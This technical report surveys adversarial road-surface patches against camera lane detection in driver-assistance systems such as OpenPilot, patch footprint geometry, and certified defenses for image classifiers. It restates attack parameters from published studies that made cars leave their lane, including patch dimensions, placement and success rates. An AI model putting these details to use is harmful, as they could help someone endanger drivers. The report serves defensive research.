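# Certified and detection-based defenses of lane perception against adversarial road-surface patches

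## Lane perception and the road-surface patch threat

Automated lane centering is a driver-assistance function that steers a car along the middle of its lane. It is Level 2 on the industry's scale of driving automation, which runs from 0 (none) to 5 (full). At Level 2, the driver must watch the road at all times and take over steering when the system errs. Tesla, Cadillac, Honda, Toyota and Volvo have sold cars with this function. Most versions detect the lane with a front camera, and the better-performing ones use a neural network to find the lane lines in the image.

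Someone who controls a small region of an image can often change a neural network's output for the whole image. Researchers call this region an adversarial patch. A road-surface patch lies flat on the road and looks like dirt, a repair or a marking. It can make the network detect bent lane lines, which the car then follows. Researchers have developed defenses against patches, some with mathematical proofs, but most are for networks that name the object in a picture or label its pixels. A lane detector outputs the shape and position of lines, and a moving car acts on that output many times a second, so it is an open question how much of the protection carries over.

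### From camera image to steering

*Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen et al., 2020) breaks a typical lane centering system into three steps: lane detection, lateral control and vehicle actuation. Its example is OpenPilot, open-source driving software from comma.ai that owners add to an existing car.

Lane detection software first crops the camera frame to the relevant stretch of road. In the versions studied, OpenPilot's network takes in a 512 × 256 pixel image and 512 numbers carried over from the previous frame. Lane lines barely change between frames, so this memory steadies the result. The network outputs three lines: the left lane line, the right lane line and a predicted driving path. Each line has 192 points, one per meter ahead of the car, with an uncertainty for every point and a confidence score for the whole line, which makes (192 × 2 + 1) × 3 = 1,155 numbers per frame. The software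 then fits a cubic curve to each line. Other lane detectors label individual pixels or report where a line crosses fixed image rows, and the choice of output format affects what can be proved about the output.

Lateral control turns the lines into a steering angle. OpenPilot computes the desired path as an average of the predicted path and the midline between the two lane lines, weighted by the uncertainty and confidence scores. Every 50 milliseconds, a model predictive controller, an algorithm that plans a short stretch ahead within the car's physical limits, computes the steering angle that keeps the car closest to this path.

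Actuation then limits how fast the steering angle can change. It runs 100 times a second and can move the angle by at most 0.25° each time. Five such steps fit between two camera frames, so one frame can turn the steering by at most 1.25°, even if the controller commands 90°. Sato and colleagues calculate that at 45 mph this shifts the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimeters. A single misread frame is therefore harmless. Persistent errors can do harm because, when the steering angle rises at a constant rate, the curvature of the car's path grows in proportion to time, its heading error roughly with the square of time, and its sideways offset roughly with the cube. A patch therefore has to keep bending the detected lane lines over many consecutive frames, while the car's own turning changes the camera's view of the patch.

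### Certificates, detectors and adaptive attacks

Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*, write a patched image as

x′ = (1 − p) ⊙ x + p ⊙ δ

Here x is the clean image, p is a mask with the value 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, δ is the attacker's content, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The attacker can set the pixels inside the mask to any value but cannot change those outside it, whereas the better-known kind of adversarial noise changes every pixel by an amount too small to see. As Sharma and colleagues point out, this usually makes a patch visible, but a patch on a road is less conspicuous because drivers expect stains and repairs there.

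Certified recovery is a proof that no patch up to a stated size, anywhere in the image, can change the defended output. If F is the defended network and P is the set of allowed masks, then the patched image x′ satisfies F(x′) = F(x) for every mask p in P and every patch content δ. Certified detection is a weaker guarantee that allows the output to change only if an alert is raised. For every allowed patch, either F(x′) = F(x) or the alert A(x′) equals 1.

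Both proofs apply to one image at a time and a patch size measured in pixels, but a patch on the road has a fixed size in meters and fills more of the image as the car approaches. Both also protect the network's output on the clean image even when that output is wrong. If the network misplaces a lane line on a clean road, certified recovery guarantees the same error when a patch is present.

An empirical detector flags image regions that probably contain a patch, and the evidence that it works comes from tests on known attacks. The strength of that evidence depends largely on whether the tests include adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defense. Such knowledge may help an attacker a great deal against a detector or a filter, but it does not help against a certified defense when the patch is within the stated size, because the proof covers every possible patch content.

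### The Dirty Road Patch study

The reference threat for lane centering is the "dirty road patch" of Sato and colleagues. They set a demanding criterion for success, which is that the car must leave its lane before an average driver could react. The required sideways distance is half the difference between the lane width and the car's width. For a Toyota RAV4, mirrors included, this is 0.735 m in a standard 3.6 m highway lane and 0.285 m in a 2.7 m local lane. They set the time limit at 2.5 s, the lowest of several reaction times in official driving guidance.

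The main experiment tested OpenPilot 0.7.0 in 80 scenarios from recorded real-world drives. It assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the system and a victim driving at the speed limit with no car close ahead. The patches were 5.4 m wide and 24 to 36 m long, began 7 m in front of the car, and contained only gray tones darker than lane paint. Where a patch ran over the real lane lines, the lines appeared on it unchanged. The attack succeeded in 97.5% of scenarios at the least conspicuous setting and in all of them at the two more conspicuous settings. Successful attacks took about 0.9 s on average, or 18 camera frames. In a survey of 100 people with driving experience, fewer than a quarter would have taken over driving before the patch took effect, even with the most conspicuous patch.

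The patch area is 5.4 m across, wider than a highway lane, and includes the lane markings as well as the road between them. A defense that covers the suspected patch could cover the lane lines too.

Success also depended heavily on the length of the patch area. The table compares success rates at four lengths with those of two simpler attacks on the same area.

| Length of patch area | Dirty road patch | Patch prepared for a single camera frame | Best-placed solid white line |
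|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 66.25% | 0% | 2.5% |
| 18 m | 82.5% | 8.75% | 13.75% |
| 24 m | 90.75% | 21.25% | 31.25% |
| 36 m | 100% | 50% | 53.75% |

The steering limit probably explains much of this. At 65 mph a car crosses 12 m of road in about 0.4 s and 36 m in about 1.2 s, and the sideways offset takes most of a second to build up. In the last column, an ordinary white line of modest length hardly moved the car on roads that already have lane markings, which suggests that the threat is more than the network mistaking a fake line for a real one.

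The patch does not have to be continuous. Sato and colleagues divided the 36 m area into 15 pieces of 1.8 by 7.2 m and tested attacks that used only some of them. The success rate was 98.8% with twelve pieces, 93.8% with eight and 76.3% with six. The average success time was 1.28 s with eight pieces and 1.63 s with six. Scattered pieces are harder for certified defenses to cover, because a proof for one patch of a stated size applies to eight pieces only if a single allowed mask can enclose them all, and that mask may have to be nearly as large as the full area.

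Other variations weakened the attack only a little. It still succeeded at least 88% of the time when the car started near the edges of the lane. New patches built for two older OpenPilot networks, with quite different internal designs, succeeded 90% and 100% of the time. Patches built for one network and tested on another worked 63% of the time on average, so having the wrong software version hinders an attacker, but not enough for a defender to rely on it.

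The team did not drive a real car over a real, full-size patch. For the 80 scenarios, software drew the patch into recorded camera frames and recomputed the view as the car drifted. To check that the pattern survives printing and photography, the team printed a road at 1:12 scale, with a patch equivalent to 4.8 by 12 m, and set OpenPilot's camera in front of it. OpenPilot's steering command was 24.5° to the left, compared with the 23.4° the patch was designed to produce and 0.9° to the right without the patch. The command stayed at roughly 20° or more to the left under twelve lighting levels, from 15 to 1,210 lux, and at 23.4° or more from 45 camera positions. The detected lane lines also bent to the left in videos the team took while moving the camera above the model road. Because the steering commands did not move the camera, the miniature test could not show where a car would have ended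 up.

Closed-loop driving, in which the car's movements change what the camera sees, was tested in a simulator. The older version 0.6.6 steered into a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck in every run, across 18 starting positions. The patch there was 70 m long, about twice the length used with the recorded drives.

Sato and colleagues tested a real vehicle, a 2019 Toyota Camry at about 28 mph, by replacing the network's output with a sequence of attacked lane lines from the simulator instead of laying a patch on the road. The car hit cardboard obstacles beside its lane in all ten runs. This is good evidence of what a car does once its lane lines are wrong, but the test did not measure how often a patch makes them wrong. The lane departure warning stayed silent because it relied on the same lane detection as the steering, a dependence that matters for anyone designing a defense. Automatic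 emergency braking never triggered either. The researchers acknowledge that they did not run an end-to-end test, citing safety and the lack of a private test site.

### Filters on the camera image

The same study contains an early test of patch defenses on a lane detector. Sato and colleagues tried five methods that transform the input image and leave the network alone:

- JPEG compression, at six quality levels
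- a reduction in color depth, from 8 bits per channel to between 7 and 2
- Gaussian noise, a random change to every pixel
- median blurring, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighborhood
- an autoencoder, a second network that compresses the image and rebuilds it from what it has learned of normal road scenes

For each filter and strength, they recorded how often the attack succeeded and how often the car stayed in its lane with the filter on and no patch present. Every filter lowered the attack's success rate at some setting, but only at settings where the car also began to leave its lane in ordinary driving. At settings that did not harm ordinary driving, the attack still succeeded in 99 to 100% of scenarios.

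They suggest that such filters mainly target noise too faint for people to see, whereas a road patch consists of visible shades of gray. In describing the test, they don't mention rebuilding the patches to withstand each filter. If they used the ordinary patches, an attacker who adapted to the filters would have done at least as well.

Five years later, *Securing the Lane* (2025) reported a more hopeful result for four lane detection networks (RESA, SCNN, ResNet-50 and ERFNet) in the driving simulator MetaDrive. It tested Gaussian noise, Gaussian blur and adversarial training, which means training the network on attacked images together with the correct answers. Noise and adversarial training significantly reduced attack success without a loss of accuracy, but blur did not.

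The two studies' results conflict only on Gaussian noise, and several differences in design could account for that. Neither study found blurring of much use. Sato and colleagues left adversarial training, which changes the network itself, for future work, so they had no earlier result on it to contradict.

*Highway Hijackers* (Blazevic, Toch and Basic, 2024), an earlier study from Graz University of Technology, used the same four networks and the same simulator. The networks label each pixel with the probability that it belongs to a lane line. The software samples points from these maps, projects them into a view from above and fits a quadratic curve to each line. A simple controller then steers toward the midpoint between the two lines at the bottom of the image, and the simulated car brakes if the software finds no lanes. OpenPilot's network, by contrast, had a memory of earlier frames,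 a desired path that reached far ahead and a strict limit on each change of steering.

The attacks differed as well. Blazevic and colleagues generated each patch at one moment of the drive, then either fixed it at the bottom of the camera image or rendered it on the simulated road. In the comparison by Sato and colleagues, patches generated for a single frame did far worse than patches that accounted for the car's movement. If *Securing the Lane* kept the Graz design, its defenses may have been tested against a weaker attack, which a small amount of noise can counter more easily.

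The studies also define attack success differently. In the Graz study, an attack succeeded if the car left the roadway, or if the system found fewer than two lanes during more than half of the last 20 simulation steps. This criterion did not account for driver reaction time. If a car drifted half a meter across a local lane line within 2.5 s and then recovered, the attack would count as successful under the criterion of Sato and colleagues but as failed in the Graz study. Loss of detection counts as success in the Graz study even if the car stops safely in its lane. A defense that only restored detection would therefore lower the success rate there, but this would not be evidence that it keeps the lane position accurate to within a few tens of centimeters.

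The finding on noise is therefore worth following up, but it does not overturn the older one. A follow-up study would have to test noise on one network against patches built to withstand it, and count lane departures within the reaction time.

*Beyond Crash* (2026) studied a related target and gives some reason to doubt that local gradient smoothing would protect lane perception. It tested this filter, which dampens image regions with unusually sharp changes, against patches that draw a driving model onto a route of the attacker's choice. It did not test several other patch defenses because they take much longer to compute. On 14 routes with one intersection each, the filter did little more than disrupt the end of the attacker's route. In four of the runs that counted as failed attacks, the car still completed 98 to 99% of that route. Even after smoothing, the patch region's gradient magnitude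 was about ten times that of its surroundings. The attack already allowed for unfavorable changes in the background around the patch, and that tolerance seems to have helped it withstand the filter too.

### Lane software since the study

OpenPilot no longer steers the way version 0.7.0 did. In its release post *openpilot 0.11*, comma.ai dates the change to 2021, when it began shipping models trained end to end to plan the drive from camera images, without using lane lines or other hand-coded features. A later release, *openpilot 0.10*, introduced training with a world model, a network that predicts how the scene ahead will change after each action. The learned plans replaced the hand-coded model predictive control. The software still predicts lane lines, but only to draw them on the screen.

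On current OpenPilot, a proof that no patch can move the predicted lane lines would protect the display. It would not limit a patch's effect on steering, because the driving policy still depends on images of the same road surface.

*Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a retest, using OpenPilot 0.9.7 in the MetaDrive simulator. The researchers added a 3% error to the model's planned curvature as the simulated car crossed the patch area, rather than showing the network a patch. They chose the size of the error to match published results, including those of the Dirty Road Patch study. Without a safety system or driver to intervene, every run with this error ended in a lane departure or side collision. At best, combining a driver who reacts in 2.5 s with emergency braking and checks on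 the steering commands prevented about half of these accidents. The experiment measures how the newer software handles a wrong plan, but the researchers assumed that a road patch can still cause an error that large, and this assumption still needs testing.

In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested adversarial training, image processing, contrastive learning and diffusion models as defenses for OpenPilot and the object detector YOLO. They studied road signs and the distance to the car ahead, so the results on lane lines still date from OpenPilot 0.7.0.

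Patch tests on other end-to-end driving models have had mixed results. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) tested driving agents in the simulator CARLA. On a straight road, a patch made one agent's network aim toward the opposing lane, but the agent's hand-written rules kept the steering normal. The car committed a lane infraction only after the researchers switched those rules off. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested physical patches on planners that generate a whole trajectory at once. The patches mainly caused frontal collisions, and the rates of leaving the road or driving the wrong way stayed at 0%. Those tests used one representative driving log, so they cannot rule out lane departures in general. *Beyond Crash*, however, shows that a patch can divert an end-to-end model over a long distance.

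Given these results, it is unsafe to assume either that the 97.5% figure carries over to current OpenPilot or that the end-to-end design has removed the problem. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) supports the first caution by citing earlier work in which attacks that made a detector fail more than 70% of the time sometimes had no effect on the complete driving system. In the paper's own tests, false lane lines projected onto the track did cause large steering errors in physical vehicles, but these were small research cars moving at 1 to 2 m/s, and the tests did not use a printed patch.

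Sato and colleagues could test only OpenPilot, the one production system with open code that they knew of, and they left open whether Tesla's or General Motors' systems share its weakness. Researchers at Tencent had earlier led a Tesla on Autopilot to follow fake lane lines made of white stickers, but the road had no lane markings, and lane centering is not meant for such roads. At the time, Level 2 cars generally relied on front cameras and lacked lidar (laser ranging) and detailed lane maps, either of which could have served as a cross-check. That description is now several years old, and such software can change quickly, as OpenPilot's has. Defenses for lane lines remain relevant to any car that still steers by them or uses them for lane departure warnings, but outsiders can't easily tell how many current models do.

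## How large a road patch appears in the camera image

The pixel footprint of a road patch is the set of pixels it covers in one camera image. Comparing the patch with the size limit of a certified defense requires this footprint. On a flat road, the footprint depends on the camera's height and focal length and on the distance to the patch.

### The projection formulas

In the simplest camera model, the pinhole camera, every ray of light passes through a single point. The focal length f, measured in pixels, sets the scale, so an object 1 m wide and 10 m away spans f/10 pixels. Suppose the camera looks straight ahead from a height h above a flat road. A point on the road at distance Z then appears fh/Z rows below the horizon, and a width W at that distance spans fW/Z pixels.

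A thin strip of road of length dZ fills (fh/Z²) dZ rows, and each of these rows is fW/Z pixels wide. Adding up the strips from the patch's near edge at Z1 to its far edge at Z2 gives the footprint:

A = (W f² h / 2)(1/Z1² − 1/Z2²)

The footprint is a trapezoid with its wide side at the bottom. The smallest upright rectangle around it is fW/Z1 pixels wide and fh(1/Z1 − 1/Z2) rows high. The trapezoid fills (1 + Z1/Z2)/2 of that rectangle, which is little more than half for a long patch close to the car.

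### A 36 m patch seven meters ahead

The largest patch that Sato and colleagues used on recorded drives was 5.4 m wide and 36 m long and began 7 m ahead of the car, so Z1 is 7 m and Z2 is 43 m. The recordings come from *comma2k19* (Schafer, Santana and colleagues, 2018), a dataset that comma.ai filmed with its own dashcam. Its documentation lists the camera's position and orientation for every frame, but not its focal length, frame size or height above the road. The focal length of about 910 pixels comes from comma.ai's *calib challenge*, a public exercise in estimating camera angles from dashcam video. The frame size of 1164 × 874 pixels is the one listed for the older device in ai-hpc's *camerad*, a third-party guide to OpenPilot's camera software. The height of 1.22 m is an assumption, plausible for a camera behind a windshield. A camera 10% higher would make the patch's footprint in the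 image 10% larger.

With these values the patch covers about 54,000 pixels, or 5.3% of the frame. The rectangle around it measures 702 × 133 pixels, which is 60% of the frame's width, 15% of its height and 9% of its area.

A patch's length has little effect on how much of the frame it covers. A 12 m patch in the same place covers 4.7% of the frame, and the 70 m patch from the simulator tests would cover 5.4%. Cutting the patch from 36 m to 12 m removes only a ninth of its pixels but lowered the attack's success rate by about a third. The far end of the patch adds few pixels in the first frame, but it appears up close a second later. The area a patch covers in a single frame is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous it is.

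### What the network sees

*Level 2 Autonomous Driving on a Single Device* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenPilot warps each frame to match the view from a standard virtual camera and keeps only a narrow field of view. The resulting image is 512 × 256 pixels, with the same 910-pixel focal length as the original frame and the horizon about 48 rows from the top. The patch is therefore as large as in the original frame, but the image has only about an eighth as many pixels.

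At 7 m the patch is 702 pixels wide, but the input is only 512 pixels wide, so the near end of the patch does not fit. The patch fills the full width of every row that shows its surface nearer than 9.6 m. After the crop cuts off its sides, the patch covers 38% of the input. The rectangle around the visible part spans the full width of the input and about half its height.

The table gives the share of the image for 5.4 m wide patches at several distances, with the car centered on the patch.

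| Distance to near edge | 36 m patch, full frame | 36 m patch, network input | 12 m patch, full frame | 12 m patch, network input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 0.2% | 1.8% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 15 m | 1.1% | 8.4% | 0.8% | 6.4% |
| 7 m | 5.3% | 38% | 4.7% | 34% |
| 5 m | 10.6% | 58% | 9.8% | 52% |

The bottom row of the network's input shows the road 5.3 m ahead. At 65 mph and 20 frames a second, the car moves 1.45 m between frames, so the near edge of the 36 m patch drops out of the input by the third frame. The patch continues to cover more than half of the input until its far edge is about 15 m away. An attack that succeeds in 0.9 s at that speed ends before then, so the patch fills about half of the input in nearly every frame of the attack.

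A narrower patch helps a defender only by covering proportionally less of the image. In *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*, Sato and Chen (2021) used patches 3.6 m wide and 36 m long, also 7 m ahead, on a different set of road videos. Through OpenPilot's camera, such a patch would cover 3.6% of the frame and 28% of the network's input.

These shares depend on the field of view, not the number of pixels. *Integrated Design and Reproducible Feasibility Analysis of a Four-Wheel Rover* (2026) applies the same width formula to a feature 12 inches wide at 50 feet. The feature spans about 71 pixels in an image 4,608 pixels wide and about 30 when the same view is scaled to 1,920 pixels, or about 1.5% of the width in both cases. A different lens does change the share. According to ai-hpc, a newer comma.ai device has two road-facing cameras with frames of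 1928 × 1208 pixels, one with a focal length of 2,648 pixels and a wide-angle one with 567. At 7 m, the 36 m patch would cover roughly 20% of the first camera's frame and 0.9% of the wide-angle camera's.

According to *comma.ai openpilot Codebase Analysis*, OpenPilot's network has taken both a narrow and a wide view as input since version 0.10. The virtual camera for the wide view has half the focal length, so the same patch fills about 10% of the wide view and 38% of the narrow one. A proof for the newer network would have to account for the patch in both views at once.

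### From a share of the image back to meters

A defender may start from the other end, with a proof that covers patches up to a given share of the image, and ask what that means on the road. Solving the area formula for the length L gives

L = 1/√(1/Z1² − 2A/(W f² h)) − Z1

If the expression under the root is zero or negative, a patch of any length fits the budget, because even an endless strip of road covers only W f² h/(2 Z1²) pixels. The next table shows the longest 5.4 m wide patch that fits each of four budgets. The values for the network's input at 7 m account for the part of the patch that the crop cuts off.

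| Budget | Full frame, 7 m | Full frame, 15 m | Full frame, 30 m | Network input, 7 m | Network input, 15 m | Network input, 30 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.3 m | 4.7 m | any length | 0.06 m | 0.4 m | 3.9 m |
| 1% | 0.7 m | 22 m | any length | 0.1 m | 0.9 m | 9.8 m |
| 2% | 1.8 m | any length | any length | 0.2 m | 1.9 m | 52 m |
| 5% | 17 m | any length | any length | 0.6 m | 7.1 m | any length |

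At 30 m, a budget of 2% allows a patch longer than any in the road tests, but at 7 m the same budget on the network's input allows a strip only 20 cm long. Because the car keeps moving toward the patch, the budget has to cover it at the closest distance at which it is still fully in view.

Smaller patches reach the same limit later in the approach. A 1 m square patch straight ahead covers 0.03% of the network's input at 30 m. It passes 2% at about 6.8 m and peaks just below 4% at 5.3 m, when its near edge reaches the bottom of the image. A 5% budget would therefore be large enough for this patch throughout the approach, as long as the proof's budget is a pixel count and the road is flat.

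A lane-position tolerance set in pixels allows a larger error in metres at greater distances. A common benchmark for lane detectors accepts a lane point if it lies within 20 pixels of the correct position, a threshold for which Sato and Chen found no justification. With OpenPilot's focal length, 20 pixels correspond to 0.15 m at a distance of 7 m and to 0.66 m at 30 m.

### Pitch, slope and lens distortion

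Real cameras do not look exactly level. The *calib challenge* notes that the camera's pitch (its up or down tilt) and yaw (its sideways angle) vary from one installation to the next. A one-degree change in pitch moves the footprint up or down the image by 16 rows but hardly changes its size. This shift matters little for a certificate that covers every position in the image, but it matters a lot for one that uses image rows to measure distance. If the software does not correct for pitch, road that is 30 m away appears to be 53 m away when the car's nose dips by one degree and 21 m away when it rises by one degree.

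OpenPilot requires a calibration drive after installation and then keeps updating the camera angles on the road. NVIDIA's *Feature-based Camera Self-Calibration*, from its driving software documentation, likewise describes relying on factory calibration alone as unrealistic for the accuracy that lane-holding needs. These methods estimate how the camera sits in the car and may be too slow to follow a sudden dip under braking.

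The road's slope also changes the patch's size in the image. If the road begins to rise at the near edge of the patch, with a grade s relative to the road under the car, the area formula still holds with h + sZ1 in place of h. A 3% rise tilts the patch toward the camera, which makes its footprint 17% larger at 7 m and 74% larger at 30 m. A 3% fall shrinks it by the same percentages.

Lens distortion bends the straight edges of the trapezoid. The effect should be small near the center of a narrow view and larger near the borders of a wide-angle image, where the pinhole formula overstates sizes. Software can correct most of the distortion given the lens parameters, but resampling the image spreads each pixel over its neighbors, so the corrected footprint needs a small margin.

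The camera usually sees only part of a long patch. Sato and colleagues mention that usually only the first four frames contained the complete patch. In the other frames, the area formula must count only the part inside the image border, as in the figures for the network's input. This doesn't affect a proof, which only has to cover the visible pixels.

### One rectangle around a long patch

Many patch defenses assume that the patch is a single upright rectangle, or even a square, of limited size. Such a defense still protects against a trapezoid if the rectangle is large enough to enclose it, but the rectangle then includes pixels the attacker does not control. For the 36 m patch in the full frame, the trapezoid covers 5.3% of the image and the rectangle 9%. A square around the same patch would be 702 pixels wide and cover almost half the frame.

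A long, thin shape to one side of the car leaves far more of its upright bounding rectangle empty. This is because lines parallel to the road run diagonally in the image toward the vanishing point, where they appear to meet on the horizon. For example, a painted line 10 cm wide and 36 m long, beginning 7 m ahead and 1.8 m to the right of the camera, covers 0.8% of the network's input, but the rectangle around it covers about 21%. A defense that can certify only a 1% rectangle offers no guarantee against this line, even though the line covers less than 1% of the input.

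Splitting a patch into separate pieces makes the mismatch worse. Sato and colleagues divided the patch area into 15 pieces, each 1.8 by 7.2 m on the road. In the first frame, a piece in the nearest row covers about 14,000 pixels and one in the farthest row about 220. Eight pieces can cover between 3,600 and 51,000 pixels, depending on which eight the attacker chooses. If the attacker uses only the near left and far right pieces, the rectangle around them covers about four times as many pixels as the two pieces together.

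The threat model can instead allow several small rectangles at once, but it must then fix their number and sizes. The number of possible placements also grows quickly, which affects how many masks a defense has to try. In their main experiment, Sato and colleagues let the attack alter only half of the patch's pixels, but a defender who doesn't know which half still has to allow for all of them.

### A size limit in meters

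The projection formulas suggest a better way to state the limit. In the definition of certified recovery, P is the set of masks that the attacker may use. Instead of every rectangle up to a certain number of pixels, P can contain the image of every W by L rectangle that fits on the visible road. A patch whose lower edge lies v rows below the horizon is then at most

(W/h) v pixels wide and v²L/(fh + vL) rows high.

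If a patch is as wide as the camera is high above the road, its width in pixels at the lower edge equals the number of pixel rows between that edge and the horizon, whatever the focal length.

For the 1 m square straight ahead, this gives a mask of 171 × 33 pixels at the bottom of the network's input, and one of about 30 × 2 pixels at 30 m. A defense with a fixed limit of 171 × 33 pixels everywhere would also have to protect against a patch 5.6 m wide and some 240 m long that begins 30 m away. That guarantee is unnecessary and would reduce the defense's accuracy or increase its computing time. A limit in meters avoids this problem and can be compared directly with the patches in road tests. However, the 5.4 by 36 m patch still fills more than half of the network's input at close range under either kind of limit.

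The same idea is simpler in a bird's-eye view, an image warped to look as if it were taken from straight above. Sato and colleagues placed their patches in such a view because the number of pixels per meter is constant there. A patch on a flat road keeps its size and shape as the car approaches, so limiting it to a rectangle of fixed pixel size also limits its size in meters. The drawback is low resolution at a distance, since a 1 m square at 30 m has only about 36 pixels in the original image, and warping spreads them over a larger area without adding detail. The lane detector would also have to work on bird's-eye images.

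In either version, the proof depends on the calibration. The set P must include the projections for every camera height, pitch and road slope that the car might plausibly encounter, and the guarantee holds only within those ranges. The calibration should also not depend on anything the patch can alter. *Extrinsic Camera Calibration*, an online tutorial, estimates pitch and yaw from the vanishing point. If that point comes from detected lane lines, a patch that bends those lines could also shift the estimated horizon and the size limit that the defense applies.

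## How certified patch defenses for image classifiers work

Researchers built the first certified patch defenses for image classifiers, networks that give a whole picture a single label. They usually report a defense's clean accuracy and certified accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of test images that the defended classifier labels correctly when there is no patch. Certified accuracy is the share that it labels correctly and for which a proof of certified recovery or certified detection holds. Certified accuracy falls as the allowed patch grows, so it means little without a patch size.

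Most tests use one of three image collections. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of 32 × 32 pixel photos. ImageNet has 1,000 classes of larger photos, which researchers often scale to 224 × 224 pixels. At that size, a 32 × 32 patch covers 2% of the image. GTSRB has 43 classes of German traffic signs.

*Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks* (Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2023) surveys 17 defenses with vehicles in mind and finds only three underlying techniques. A defense can bound every value inside the network, limit how much of the image each part of the network processes, or mask parts of the image.

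### Interval bounds

The earliest certified patch defense was a response to the failure of filters. In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) tested local gradient smoothing, the filter that had little effect in *Beyond Crash*, on ImageNet with patches covering about 2% of the image. The classifier was right 78% of the time when the attack was designed without accounting for the filter, but only 14% of the time when the design accounted for it.

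One certified defense uses interval arithmetic. For a given patch position, each pixel inside the patch can have any brightness from 0 to 1, while every other pixel keeps its known value. The defense carries these ranges through the network layer by layer. If the inputs to a linear layer with weights W and bias b have midpoints m and half-widths r, its outputs have midpoints Wm + b and half-widths |W|r. The usual activation function, which turns negative values into zero, acts on both ends of each range. The patch cannot change the label if the correct class's lowest possible score at the last layer is above every other class's highest possible score. The check has to succeed at every patch position, and a 5 × 5 patch has 28 × 28 = 784 positions in a CIFAR-10 image.

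The proof is sound, but the ranges are usually too wide. Suppose two neurons both pass on the value of the same patch pixel, and a later neuron subtracts one from the other. Its output is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two inputs as independent and gives a range from −1 to 1. This excess width builds up from layer to layer.

Chiang and colleagues therefore trained their networks to keep the ranges narrow, which greatly reduced their accuracy. Against a 5 × 5 patch on CIFAR-10 (2.4% of the image), certified accuracy averaged 24.9%. Clean accuracy averaged 33.9%, compared with 66.5% for undefended networks. A larger network reached 30.3% certified and 47.8% clean accuracy. Against a 2 × 2 patch (0.4% of the image), its certified accuracy was 51.9%. Although trained only against squares, it certified 29.0% of images against straight lines of 25 pixels. The researchers thought the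 method was unlikely to scale to ImageNet.

### Voting among strips of the image

Derandomized smoothing runs the classifier on one narrow strip of the image at a time. Each strip yields one vote, and the label with the most votes wins. A patch can influence only the strips that overlap it. If it overlaps at most Δ strips, it cannot change the winning label when that label leads every other by more than 2Δ votes, because switching one vote from the winner to a rival reduces the lead by two.

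In an image 299 pixels wide, for example, a square patch covering 2% of the image is 42 pixels wide. If strips of 25 columns start at every column and wrap around at the edge, the patch overlaps 42 + 25 − 1 = 66 of the 299 strips. The correct label then needs a lead of more than 132 votes.

Few images produce such a lead, since 25 columns seldom show enough of an object to identify it. *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) reports that derandomized smoothing labeled only 44.4% of clean ImageNet photos correctly. It certified 17.7% of the photos against patches covering 1% of the image and 11.2% against patches covering 3%.

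Later versions use a vision transformer, a network that divides the image into small squares and can skip the hidden ones. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists three of them, with clean accuracies of 69 to 71% on ImageNet and certified accuracies of 38 to 41% against 2% patches. This is a large improvement, but narrow strips still limit both figures. With a narrower strip, the patch affects fewer votes, but each vote is based on less of the image. The survey by Xiang and colleagues describes this conflict as seemingly unresolvable.

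### Small receptive fields and robust masking

PatchGuard applies a similar idea inside the network. A convolutional network computes a grid of features, each from one region of the image, called its receptive field. In the widely used ResNet-50, this region is 483 × 483 pixels, larger than the image, so a small patch can affect most of the features. Xiang and colleagues found that a patch covering 3% of the image made the predicted label wrong for 99.9% of ImageNet images, although it raised the share of features pointing to a wrong class by only 24.5 percentage points. Because ResNet-50 averages all features, the very large values of the corrupted ones were enough to change the label.

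PatchGuard's network uses smaller convolution kernels, which shrink the receptive field to 17 × 17 pixels. If the patch is p pixels wide, the receptive field is r pixels wide and neighboring features are s pixels apart, the patch reaches at most

w = ⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉

features in each direction. With a 32-pixel patch, a 17-pixel receptive field and a spacing of 8 pixels, w is 6.

Every feature supplies evidence for each class, and PatchGuard replaces negative evidence with zero. For each class, it finds the w × w window of features with the most evidence, deletes that window and adds up the rest. It then predicts the class with the highest remaining sum.

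This limits the attacker. Suppose a wrong class has evidence t outside the patch's window, and the attacker creates evidence e inside it. PatchGuard deletes a window containing at least e, because the patch's own window was one of the candidates, so at most t remains, however large e is. The correct class can lose evidence from two windows, because the attacker can erase its evidence inside the patch's window and PatchGuard then deletes its strongest window elsewhere. The image is certified if the correct class still beats every wrong class after both losses, wherever the patch lies.

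PatchGuard needs only one pass through the network. On ImageNet, it certified 32.3% of images against patches covering 1% of the image and 19.7% against patches covering 3%. Its clean accuracy was about 55%, compared with 80% or more for ordinary networks, because it relies on features drawn from regions of only 17 × 17 pixels, which contain little information.

### One round of masks for certified detection

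Masking changes only the classifier's input. Minority Reports, the first certified defense of this type, slides a mask larger than the patch across the image and runs the classifier on each masked version. If the labels agree, the defense outputs that label, and otherwise it raises an alert. Later detectors compare the labels of the masked versions with the label of the unmasked image.

The proof needs only one mask that hides the whole patch. For example, an image might be a single row of six pixels with the correct label "stop", and the patch might be two pixels wide. Mask A hides pixels 1 to 3, mask B hides pixels 3 to 5, and mask C hides pixels 5 and 6. Any two neighboring pixels lie under one of these masks. The classifier outputs "stop" for the clean image under each mask.

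Now an attacker changes pixels 4 and 5. Mask B hides both, so the classifier receives the same input under B as before and again outputs "stop". If the label of the unmasked image has changed to "yield", the two labels disagree and the defense raises an alert. The attacker may be able to control the labels under A and C, but one disagreement is enough to trigger the alert.

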